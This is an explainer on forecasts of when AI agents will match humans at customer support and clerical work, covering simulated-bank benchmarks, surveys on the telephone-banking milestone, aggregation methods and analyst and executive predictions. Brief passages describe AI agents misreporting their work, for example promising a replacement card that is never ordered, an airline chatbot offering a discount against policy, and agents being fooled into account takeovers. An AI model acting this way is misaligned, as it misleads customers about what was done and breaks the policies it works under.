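# Forecasts of when AI assistants will match humans in customer support and routine digital office tasks

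## What does it mean for an AI to match a human at support or office work?

Customer support is the work of handling customers' questions, complaints and order changes. Routine office work, or clerical work, is the record-keeping behind it, such as entering data, comparing documents, posting payments and following up on whatever is missing. People now do nearly all of this work on a computer or telephone, which makes it an obvious candidate for automation. For about a decade, AI researchers, market analysts and software companies have tried to predict when AI will do it as well as people do.

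The United States had almost three million customer service representative jobs in 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Customer Service Representatives*. The median wage was $19.08 an hour in May 2023. Employers typically ask for a high school diploma and train new staff briefly on the job.

### A lost bank card

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated bank for testing AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools as well as writing replies. The paper includes a shortened record of one case, in which a second language model plays a customer who has lost a wallet. A human agent at a real bank would take much the same steps as those in the record.

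The customer writes that two debit cards may be gone. The AI agent looks up the bank's procedure and proposes freezing both cards, since a freeze is reversible and the wallet may turn up. It then checks the customer's identity. The bank requires the customer to correctly give at least two of four items (date of birth, email, phone number, address). A full name is not enough, and the AI agent must not reveal anything about the customer before the check. This customer gives three. The AI agent logs the check, finds the two accounts and freezes both cards. It also sees a credit card on file, asks whether that was in the wallet too, and orders a replacement when the customer says yes. Later the customer stops looking for the wallet and asks to cancel and replace the debit cards. One of the accounts is on a basic tier, which requires a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering another.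 The AI agent checks recent transactions, closes both cards and orders a replacement only for the other account.

Most of these steps change a record in the bank's database, and Shi and colleagues grade each case by the database's final state, regardless of how pleasant the conversation was. Finding the right rule is a large part of the work. The simulated bank has 698 policy and product documents, and an average case draws on about 19 of them and takes nine or ten actions.

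Support departments sort cases by difficulty. TechTarget's *Customer service tiers and escalation paths explained* describes a scheme in which customers first try help pages and chatbots (tier 0), then reach first-line staff who work from scripts and documented fixes (tier 1), then specialists with deeper knowledge and wider system access (tier 2). Engineers and outside suppliers come after that. Routine requests make up 60% to 80% of cases for teams that serve consumers. First-line staff can handle a lost payment card, for example. If a thief has already used the card and the customer disputes the charges, a specialist may have to investigate. The first-line agent then escalates the case, which means passing it up to the specialist, ideally with a record of what the customer reported and what the agent tried.

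Companies set their own rules for when the AI transfers a customer to a human, and those rules affect the figures they publish. In the simulated bank, a customer who wants a human for something the AI could handle has to ask four times. A company with that rule would report a higher resolution rate (the share of cases the AI closes without a human) than one that transfers customers at the first request, even if both used the same AI.

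### An invoice that does not match

One example of office work is an accounts clerk processing an invoice. A supplier emails a bill for 120 boxes of paper at $14 each, $1,680 in all. The clerk enters the supplier, invoice number, date and amount into the accounting system and checks the invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. The purchase order matches, but the delivery record shows only 100 boxes, so $280 of the bill is unexplained. The clerk holds the payment, asks the warehouse whether the other 20 boxes came late or never came, perhaps asks the supplier for a credit note, and posts the corrected amount when the answer arrives.

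Entering a payment takes a clerk a couple of minutes, but chasing missing information can take days, and the clerk needs to know whom to ask and when to hold the payment. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks for AI agents, includes a similar task in which the agent prepares a refund but an instruction from the account's co-owner is missing. The agent has to request the instruction from another department, and it can pass the task without ever receiving it. Evidence is also spread across systems, so an account balance, for instance, does not by itself show that the money is available.

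### How a language model becomes an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an AI agent, a developer adds a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and a program that runs them. One tool might find the cards on an account, and another might freeze a card. The model takes in the conversation so far and produces either a reply or a tool call. The program runs each tool call and adds the result to the text, which goes back to the model, and this repeats until the model produces a reply for the customer.

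The developer decides which tools the AI agent gets. In the simulated bank, the agent starts with 14 and can unlock 51 more only by finding the documents that mention them. If an office has no such tools, some agents can operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which developers call computer use.

### Four thresholds

"As well as a human" can refer to at least four events, and a forecast for one of them tells little about the others.

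Task parity means an AI completes the same share of a job's cases as a typical employee, at the same quality. If first-line staff close the right cards and order the right replacements in 930 of every 1,000 lost-card cases (an invented figure), an AI agent at parity also does so in 930. Parity is measured separately for each job, so an AI agent could reach it on lost cards and remain far from it on disputed charges.

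Indistinguishability means that customers who are not told whether they are dealing with an AI cannot identify it more often than chance. An AI agent at task parity might fail this test immediately because it answers within two seconds, at any hour, in faultless prose. It is worse for the customer if an AI passes for a person but fails at the task. For example, an AI that writes warmly and a little clumsily could seem human, yet promise that a new card is on its way and never order it. Meincke and Terwiesch (2025) point out in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* that people may resist a chatbot's advice even when they cannot tell its answers from a person's.

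Cost parity means that a case handled by AI, including the cost of errors and handovers, costs no more than one handled by a person. This threshold matters to employers because staff account for most of a contact centre's operating cost, according to the US government guide *Getting Started with your Contact Center*. Equal quality does not imply equal cost. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, two leading models succeeded about equally often, but one used about 1.7 times as many tokens (the units of text by which developers usually charge) and took roughly nine times as long. A bad system can also be cheap. In *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015, updated 2023), the programmer Dan Luu gives the example of phone trees, the recorded menus that ask callers to press a number, which are terrible compared with the people they replaced but orders of magnitude cheaper. Part of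 the saving comes from wasting callers' time, which the company's accounts don't include.

Replacement means that employers have moved the work from people to AI. Phone trees took over many hours of human work without coming near task parity or being mistaken for a person. Conversely, a bank could have an AI agent that meets the first three thresholds on lost cards and still keep its staff, out of caution or because it has other work for them. American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026) reported a survey of 206 bank executives in which 28% said AI was producing efficiency gains and 3% said it had led to workforce reductions.

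Some survey questions combine performance and cost into a single event. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

### Feasibility and adoption

A task is feasible for AI when a developer could build a system that does it, whether or not anyone uses one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave respondents a stricter definition for individual tasks, under which a task is feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to. Its questions about human-level performance included the reminder "Think feasibility, not adoption". Replacement is a matter of adoption, and it can happen years after a task becomes feasible or, as with the phone tree, before customers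 would consider the system as good as a human.

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) tried to measure feasibility across the whole economy by having two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks on a four-step scale. At the top step, an AI agent completes the whole task to the quality "a competent worker would accept", given only the goal and access. Half of the tasks reached at least partial delegation, where a human still performs or corrects some essential part, but only 2.4% reached the top step. Clerical support had the largest share of fully delegable work of any major occupational group. However, the ratings depend heavily on which model is used. The share of the world's working time rated partly or fully delegable was 35% with one model and 51% with the other.

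The condition "and access" matters a good deal in office work. One of their examples is checking a bank statement against a company's ledger, which an AI agent can finish alone if it can get into both systems but can't do at all without a login. In the four office groups, from managers to clerks, the raters flagged a lack of access on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the work.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) compared capability with use more directly. They simulated workers doing their tasks with a chatbot and estimated the time saved. Of the tasks with large predicted savings, 79% showed little recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's model. These records miss people who use other companies' models, so the true gap is probably smaller. Privacy and closed company systems were the main obstacles to saving more time, apart from things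 a chatbot cannot do at all, such as physical work.

### Which human?

The forecast date depends on which human the AI must match. The milestones in the 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues included folding laundry as well as the median clothing-store employee, transcribing speech as well as a typical human, and beating the best players at a video game. The telephone banking milestone used "human operators" as the standard, without specifying which ones. In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human".

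In customer support, the workers an AI could be compared with vary widely. They include the ideal employee, who is patient and knows the company's policies well, the average employee, and the lowest-paid worker at an outsourcing firm, who reads from a script and may be the person the customer actually reaches. Task parity uses the typical employee as the standard, but an employer deciding whether to replace people will compare the AI with whoever does the work now.

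Luu thinks most of the debate compares AI with the wrong people. Pessimists list the ways AI falls short of an ideal human, but the jobs at risk are often done by apathetic people in badly designed systems. Luu describes booking an MRI scan, which took 32 steps. The clinic had issued a referral form that no outside dentist could legally complete, rejected the dentist's attempt, insisted that it could not phone the dentist, and offered appointment times that clashed with others in its own records. Luu concludes that computers can already be as helpful as apathetic humans in a poorly designed system, but doubts they will match helpful humans in a well-designed one within a lifetime.

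This evidence is thin, since it consists of a few bad experiences from one customer. But the reasoning holds. If the typical employee is poor, task parity is easier to reach, and AI will reach it sooner than comparisons with experts suggest. However, much of what went wrong at the clinic was due to the form and the rules, and an AI agent bound by the same rules would also have refused to call the dentist. Luu partly concedes this in a footnote, wondering whether companies tend to buy automated service that is exactly as good or bad as their human service.

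A more serious difficulty is that averages hide rare, expensive errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the usual failures in simulated support as wrong information, broken policy, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. Most of these waste time, but a few are expensive. Meincke and Terwiesch recount how Air Canada's chatbot offered a bereaved traveller a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. In the lost-card case, the dangerous step is the identity check, which *FraudBench* (2026), a test built on the same simulated bank, treats as the most important safeguard against account takeovers. If an AI agent were quicker and politer than the staff but once in 1,000 cases sent a new card to a thief who took $5,000, the loss would average $5 a case. That is more than the cost of ten minutes of an employee's time, which is about $3.18 at the median wage.

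Thieves fool human agents too, so a fair comparison needs error rates for both humans and AI, which small tests cannot measure well enough. The simulated bank of Shi and colleagues has 97 tasks, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have about a 9% chance of appearing in a single run through them. A trick that fools an AI agent may also work on every copy of it until someone notices, whereas other employees may not fall for a trick that fooled a tired colleague.

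### What a forecast's date means

Forecasters usually summarize their predictions with the 50% year, the year by which a person or group gives an event an even chance of having happened. In both surveys by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, giving a probability *F*(*t*) that the event has happened by year *t*. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

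A 50% year of 2030 means the forecaster sees an even chance that the event will come after 2030, possibly much later. If it has not happened by then, that alone does not show the forecast was wrong. A large set of forecasts is easier to judge, because about half of the events should have happened by their 50% years, provided they do not all depend on the same breakthrough.

These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, some respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and named the years, while others were given years and named the probabilities. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, the first group put the 50% mark 17 years ahead and the second group put it 34 years ahead. Asking about every *occupation* instead of every *task* moved the combined forecast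 from 2047 to 2116. A difference of a few years between two surveys may therefore reflect only differences in their questions.

A forecast can be checked only if it has a defined event, a date and a way to settle it. "AI will soon handle support as well as people" has none of these. The telephone-banking milestone in the 2017 survey comes closer. It requires service as good as human operators give, without annoying customers more, and mentions ordering a replacement card, but it does not specify who would measure the annoyance. A fully checkable forecast might be that by the end of 2028, in 10,000 randomly chosen lost-card cases at a large bank, an AI agent will resolve at least as many correctly as the bank's first-line staff, as judged by auditors who do not know who handled which.

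Forecasts of when AI could do the work are hard to check, because a laboratory that could build the system may never do so. Forecasts of when AI will replace workers are easier to check against payrolls and job counts, but a support department can also shrink because the company sent the work abroad or had fewer customers that year.

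## When did AI researchers expect machines to match telephone bankers?

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers answered four large surveys that included a question about telephone banking. In the 2016 survey, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would match human telephone bankers by late 2024. The 50% date was early 2026 in the 2019 survey and 2028 at the latest in the 2023 survey. These dates are less reliable than they seem. The 31 answers from 2016 give either 2022 or 2024, depending on how they are combined. About half of those 31 respondents were asked for probabilities instead of years, and they typically put the chance by 2026 below 50%.

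### The milestone

The wording stayed the same throughout. An AI must serve a bank's telephone customers as well as its staff do, and callers must not find it more annoying than a person. The work extends to "many one-off tasks", for example arranging a new card for a caller or explaining a feature of the bank's website.

The one-off tasks make this a demanding standard. An automated phone line that handled the 50 most common requests perfectly would still fail if it helped callers with unusual problems less well than a person would. The AI also has to work by phone, so it must cope with accents, background noise and people who change their minds mid-sentence. Of the four thresholds, the milestone is closest to task parity, but it adds a condition about customers' patience. It does not require the AI to pass for a person, cost less than one or replace anyone.

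In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues asked when the milestone would be feasible for a top laboratory, so a forecast of a 50% chance by 2024 is compatible with no bank ever having such a system. In the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues instead asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", so that outsiders could check the forecasts. That requires somebody to build the system and announce it, so the 2019 dates should be later even if opinions had not changed.

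Grace and colleagues also asked about four whole occupations (retail salesperson, truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher). Retail salesperson is the closest of these to customer support. They counted an occupation as automatable when machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", so this question includes cost, which the banking milestone does not. Selling in a shop can also involve fetching and handling goods. Both differences should make the forecast date for retail later than the one for telephone banking.

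### Dates from the four surveys

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw only a few of the 32 milestones, so just 31 answered the question about telephone banking. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would match telephone bankers within 8.2 years. For retail salespeople, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2031.

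Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, mostly in the autumn of 2019. They got usable forecasts from 296 people, 43 of whom answered the telephone-banking question. They did not ask about retail.

In 2022 Grace and colleagues again surveyed researchers from the two conferences and got 738 responses. In 2023 they added four more publication venues and got 2,778 responses, or around 250 answers for each milestone. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, then compared the response rates and decided to pay everyone. Even so, only 15% of the people they reached took part.

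Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 surveys' dates for telephone banking on charts without printing the years. The 2023 survey's date must be 2028 or earlier, because a chart of milestones in date order places telephone banking between building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further to improve it), and the paper dates both to 2028 or earlier. For the 2022 survey, the writer Scott Alexander lists 2027 in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

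| Survey | Respondents | Telephone banking, averaged curves | Telephone banking, median year named | Retail salesperson, averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | late 2024 | 2022 | 2031 |
| 2019 | 296 | early 2026 | 2027 | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | plotted only | 2027 | after 2031 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2028 or earlier | not reported | after 2031 |

The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved some forecasts much earlier but barely changed the one for telephone banking. The forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier. For telephone banking, the trimmed mean among respondents who named years, which leaves out the most extreme answers, was only 1.23 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The confidence interval runs from 0.67 years later to 3.12 years earlier, and the p-value is 0.19, so the shift could easily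 be chance. The retail forecast moved 3.48 years earlier, a shift that is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.006), though it was still later than the 2016 forecast. The telephone banking forecast may have moved so little partly because it was already only about five years away, which left little room for a large change.

The change in who took part also matters. In 2023, the telephone banking forecasts of participants from the two original conferences and those from the four added venues differed by 1.3 years, about as much as the whole shift since 2022. For most other milestones, the two groups' forecasts differed by less than half a year.

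The respondents qualified by publishing AI research and did not need to know anything about banks, and Grace and colleagues caution that they are not experts in forecasting. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among those who replied as among those who did not. That may matter here because people in companies are more likely to have seen a customer-service system in use.

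### From individual answers to one date

The curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers, before averaging, is the gamma distribution. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k)θᵏ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. For a whole number *k*, this is the time needed to finish *k* steps in a row when each step takes a random time averaging *θ* years.

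For example, someone who gave the median answers from the 2016 respondents who named years would see a 10% chance of AI telephone banking within three years, 50% within six and 90% within ten. A gamma curve with *k* = 5 and *θ* = 1.28 years gives 9%, 50% and 89% at those points. The least-squares method finds the values of *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

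Averaging the curves can give a later date than most respondents expect. Suppose three people put the chance of success within five years at 90%, 60% and 0%. The average is 50%, so the group's 50% date is year five. Two of the three reach 50% sooner on their own curves, but the 0% answer lowers the average. The median probability at year five is 60%, so using the median instead would give an earlier date.

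Neither method is clearly better. The average gives weight to a lone pessimist, who may know something the others don't, while the median reduces the effect of a careless answer. Zhang and colleagues preferred a version of the median in which they took the median *k* and median *θ* across respondents and drew one curve from the pair. They cite earlier research suggesting that this gives more accurate forecasts.

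The forecast for telephone banking depends on the method used to analyse the researchers' answers. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers, the averaged curves reached a 50% chance of machines matching telephone bankers in late 2024 (2024.7), but their own method gave the first half of 2022 (2022.4). For the 2019 answers, the two methods nearly agreed, at 2026.2 and 2025.9. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast date therefore moved later by one and a half years under the first method and three and a half under the second.

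In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) ran many such variations on the 2023 data. A gamma curve usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points, and some fits were very bad, but replacing it with more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast. Switching from the mean to the median had a large effect. Adamczewski chose the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

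Extreme answers would distort a simple average of the years. Some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues entered in 2023 as 100,000,000 years, and one such answer would outweigh thousands of others. In the averaged curves, the same answer counts as a probability near zero, so it has only a limited effect on the average.

Alexander's 2022 date for telephone banking matches the median answer of the 16 people in the 2016 survey who named years, which was six years. Other entries do too. For example, the median for amateur-level translation was seven years, and Alexander lists 2023. The 2027 date from the 2022 survey is presumably the same statistic, which would make that year's median five years. Alexander's dates, which come from neither kind of curve, fairly summarize what half the respondents answered, but they leave out everyone who had to name probabilities.

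### Naming years or naming probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to name either the years for given probabilities (the "fixed-probabilities" framing) or the probabilities for given years (the "fixed-years" framing). The two tasks are equivalent for someone with a settled view, since both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time.

Asking researchers to name years produced different forecasts from asking them to name probabilities. In 2016, those who named years gave a median of six years for telephone banking, or 2022. The 15 who named probabilities gave a median of a 40% chance by 2026 and 75% by 2036. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2029, seven years later than the first group's median.

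The gap also appeared outside banking and in larger samples. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent in 2016 expected AI to be able to do either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on the framing. The much larger 2023 survey showed the same effect for retail salespeople. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median person who named probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043, while roughly 85% of people who named years put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner.

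Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing gives better forecasts, so they gave both equal weight. This is reasonable, but it puts the late-2024 date between the forecasts of two groups that disagreed, so the date may not represent the typical view of either.

One possible explanation is that respondents treat the years in the question as a hint. If the options are 10, 20 and 50 years, they may conclude that 10 years is soon and give it a modest probability. The 2019 survey is a rough test of this, because Zhang and colleagues offered 1, 5 and 10 years for the milestones instead. Respondents asked for probabilities for telephone banking gave a median of 40% within five years and 90% within ten, which puts the 50% point at about six years. Those asked for years gave a median of eight, so the usual gap between the two groups was reversed.

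The same thing happened with folding laundry and writing a history essay, where the median year named was ten years away but the median probability for five years away was already 50%. For human-level AI, where Zhang and colleagues kept the distant options, the usual gap remained. Translation was an exception, since people who named probabilities still gave later dates despite the nearer options. Each of these groups had only 13 to 26 members, so I would not rely heavily on any one comparison, but together they suggest that many respondents worked out an answer on the spot.

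### Does the date recede as it approaches?

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast for telephone banking slipped five years, from 2022 to 2027. Across all 32 milestones, Alexander found a smaller median slip of three years. The mean slip was only about one year because the forecasts for three distant milestones, two in mathematics and one about writing a bestseller, moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

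Alexander connects this to Platt's law, which says that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about 30 years away, no matter when someone makes them. On this account, respondents choose a distance that sounds right. They might say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but good people are working on it, and they would mean the same thing in 2016 and in 2022. If every forecaster did this, the predicted dates would slip by one year every year, whereas if forecasters kept to a fixed date until they learned something new, the dates would not slip. The median slip was three years over six years, halfway between these two cases.

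However, forecasters can have a good reason to push a date back. Someone who gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2024 and sees no success by 2022 should usually move the date later. The averaged curve from 2016 gave AI telephone banking a 25% chance by late 2019, 50% by late 2024 and 75% by 2033. By mid-2022 it had reached roughly 39%. If the milestone was still unmet then, half of the remaining 61% fell before about 2031, so someone who believed the averaged curve should have moved the 50% year from 2024 to about 2031 without any other news. Someone who held the narrower curve in the worked example (*k* = 5) should have moved it only from 2022 to 2024. The 2027 date lies between 2024 and 2031, so the slip on this one milestone is weak evidence that respondents were merely placing it a comfortable number of years away each time.

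In the averaged curves, the time until the 50% year also shrank, from 8.2 years in 2016 to about six and a half in 2019 and at most about five in 2023. The drop from 2016 to 2019 is more striking because the 2019 figure is for a public achievement.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, which should be the best way to see whether individuals keep pushing their dates back. Only three of them had answered the telephone-banking question. The date from their averaged curves moved from 2043 to 2046, about as many years as had passed between the surveys, while the median method's date moved from 2029 to 2059. With three people, these results show little except how unstable the methods are in small samples.

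### How accurate were the forecasts?

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 and was at first impressed. Six milestones had arrived before the median forecast year, and six had arrived after it or were overdue. Telephone banking was overdue, since its median forecast was 2022 and Alexander judged that no AI had yet managed it. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which respondents were 90% sure it would be reached. Alexander counted the forecast of 2023 for a good high-school history essay as exactly right.

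The essay result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. The 20 people who named years gave a median of seven years, or 2023, while the combined forecast was 2026. The 22 people who named probabilities gave a median chance of 25% by 2026, so someone grading only their answers would have called the survey too pessimistic.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before the median year that respondents named, and none arrived late or on time. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, including winning at poker, which respondents expected in 2027 although an AI had beaten top players in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected the milestones also correlated only weakly with the order in which they arrived,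 at 0.1 to 0.2.

Part of this result was guaranteed, because Alexander was writing about a year after the survey and the earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could yet have missed its forecast date. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived even though respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, this should have happened for about three of the 32 milestones at most. It happened for eight, so respondents in 2022 do seem to have underestimated how fast some abilities would arrive.

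It is also hard to decide when a milestone has been met. Alexander used three judges and acknowledged that the grading was difficult and subjective. Zhang and colleagues graded many of the same milestones and reached different answers. They counted two as achieved by January 2022, poker and a set of Atari video games. Alexander still listed the Atari milestone as unmet in 2023, but dated simple Python programming and grouping unfamiliar images to 2021, neither of which Zhang and colleagues had counted. The 2016 forecasts implied about four successes by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven, so Zhang and colleagues' stricter count of two was within the range.

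Telephone banking is harder to grade than most milestones on the list, such as winning at poker, because a judge would need to compare an AI with human operators over many unusual requests and also measure callers' annoyance. Written tests such as the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues cover only part of this, since they involve no phone call and don't measure how pleasant the conversation was. Zhang and colleagues noted that some milestones may already have been feasible but untested. This could have been true of telephone banking in 2023, when Alexander judged it unmet.

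## What do analysts, companies and AI laboratories predict?

In the surveys, researchers mostly predicted what AI could do. Market analysts, software companies and the heads of AI laboratories tend to forecast what will happen to jobs and budgets. Most of their dates fall between 2026 and 2030, and several have passed. The modest forecasts for those past dates came roughly true, but there is no good evidence that any of the dramatic ones did, and some are worded too loosely to score.

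### Forecasts for customer support

Gartner, a firm that sells technology research to businesses, forecast in August 2022 that AI would cut the cost of contact-centre labour by $80 billion in 2026 (Gartner, 2022). It estimated that the world had about 17 million human agents, and it expected AI to automate 10% of their interactions by 2026, up from 1.6% in 2022. Gartner counted an interaction as automated even if AI handled only part of it. It thought that software that only took a caller's name, policy number and reason for calling could save up to a third of the time a human agent spends on the call.

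These figures are hard to reconcile. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of labour costs, a saving of $80 billion would require total labour costs of $800 billion, or about $47,000 for each of the 17 million agents. A full-time American representative on the median wage earned about $40,000 in 2023, and outsourced staff cost far less. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, put the cost of an Indian call-centre worker at ₹8 to ₹20 a minute including overheads, or roughly $6 to $14 an hour. A large part of the $80 billion would therefore have to come from shortening calls that people still finish.

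Gartner (2025) forecast that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a human by 2029, cutting operating costs by 30%. Both numbers could be right, because common issues tend to take less time to resolve. For example, a team might receive 60 order queries that take 4 minutes each and 40 disputes that take 12 minutes each. An AI that resolves 80% of the order queries closes 48 of the 100 cases but saves only 192 of the 720 minutes, or 27% of the team's time. The AI also costs money to run, and Gartner expects that cost to exceed $3 per resolved case by 2030, according to Ravindran and colleagues.

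*AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, published by the research firm Forrester in May 2026, goes further, predicting that 49% of current customer service jobs will disappear by 2030. Forrester's analysts built two staffing models, one looking two years ahead and the other five, from assumed staffing ratios and containment rates (the share of contacts that AI finishes without a human). The article does not give the assumed rates. How many jobs disappear also depends heavily on how long the remaining cases take. In the example above, a company that cut staff in proportion to the containment rate would remove 48% of the jobs, although the AI had removed only 27% of the work.

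Forrester expects the largest job cuts in contact centres that receive hundreds of thousands of enquiries a month, mostly from consumers. In TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*, the Forrester analyst Kate Leggett expects retail, hospitality and food service to lose more jobs than banking or insurance, where the questions are harder. Leggett also says some contact centres will never reach the projected automation rates because they have not organised their data and processes.

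Other Forrester figures are much lower. In January 2026 Forrester (2026) forecast that AI and automation would eliminate only 6% of US jobs by 2030, or 10.4 million, and called widespread replacement unlikely. Renascence's *Forrester* (2026), a news item from a customer-experience consultancy, reports that Forrester also projects roughly 350,000 fewer human agents in the United States by 2031, about 12% of the almost three million customer service representatives the country had in 2022. The figures may count different things, since the 49% seems to cover whole departments, including team leads and schedulers, and leaves out the jobs Forrester expects AI supervision to create. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* describes estimates of job losses as "all over the place".

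The software company Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin, published a timeline that looks at kinds of question instead of jobs. Intercom's *The timeline to fully automated Customer Service*, apparently from early 2025, divides customers' queries into four types, each about a quarter of the total:

- Informational queries have the same answer for everyone, such as whether a shop ships to Ireland.
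- Personalised queries, such as where an order is, require the AI to read the customer's record.
- Actions, such as a refund, require it to change the record.
- Troubleshooting requires it to understand complicated situations and systems, and sometimes to negotiate with other people.

Intercom considered the first three technically solved. Together they would cover 75% of queries, but many of its customers were at 50% or a little more. Intercom attributed the gap to set-up work. Many companies have never written down how they handle a given request, and what they have written is often wrong. The next step would be an AI that works out these unwritten rules and builds its own connections to company systems. Intercom said this could be 12 to 18 months away or could take two to three years, and it advised managers to bet on the earlier date.

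Some executives expected change sooner. K. Krithivasan, chief executive of the Indian outsourcing company TCS, predicted in April 2024 that AI could do much of the work of call-centre staff in "maybe a year or so", in a remark excerpted on Slashdot. The technology investor David Sacks predicted in September 2024 that AI would replace all first-line support in two to three years, according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks forecasts from the *All-In* podcast.

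Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made similar predictions without giving a date. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he was asked which jobs AI would disrupt. He said some areas would be "totally, totally gone" and immediately went on to support bots, which he said could already do everything a company's human agents could, without mistakes (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). Earlier in the same conversation, he had said of the labour market that "no one knows what happens next". That September, on *The Tucker Carlson Show*, he was confident that "a lot of" the people who provide support by phone or computer would lose their jobs to AI that did the work better, as Roche (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*.

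### Forecasts for office work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In Axios' scenario, employers would notice the savings almost overnight, stop creating posts and filling vacancies, and then replace existing staff with AI.

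Amodei's account has changed several times since. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in January 2026. In May, Amodei suggested instead that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's day and makes them about ten times as productive. In June, he again warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

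The May version of the argument depends on how much more of the product people want. Altman made a similar argument about programmers at the Federal Reserve conference, saying the world might want 100 or even 1,000 times as much software. The argument works less well for clerks. If AI did 90% of the work on each invoice, an accounts clerk would need ten times as many invoices to stay fully employed, and a company would not buy ten times as much paper just because the bills had become cheap to process. The clerk could take on other duties instead, but would then be doing a different job.

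Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the forecast with the nearest deadline. In a *Financial Times* interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said AI would fully automate most tasks in white-collar computer work, including accounting and project management, within 12 to 18 months. Fortune (2026) reported the interview on 13 February 2026, so the deadline falls between February and August 2027. TechRadar reported this as a forecast that AI could replace white-collar *roles*, which is a stronger claim because a role can remain after AI takes over most of its tasks.

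Scenarios give more detail about office assistants. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a possible timeline of AI development. Scott Alexander also graded the researcher surveys. In this scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise "personal assistants" that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet, but few people use them. *AI 2027* predicted that these agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%.

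By early 2026 the best public model in the story scores 80% and resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It is still bad at simple tasks that take a long time, but savvy workers use it to automate the routine parts of their jobs. In late 2026 a version ten times cheaper appears, and AI has started to take some jobs and create others. In January 2027 the leading company begins updating its newest model every day with fresh training data. This continual learning happens in the developer's data centre, which is different from learning one office's habits by working there.

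The Centre for Future Generations describes a slower scenario, called "Plateau", in which models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning because developers are running out of useful data. In this scenario, smaller, cheaper models become the main source of progress from 2027.

### How the forecasts have turned out so far

The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made. None of them is about whether people can tell an AI from a human. Altman even said it did not matter that the voice on the support line was an AI.

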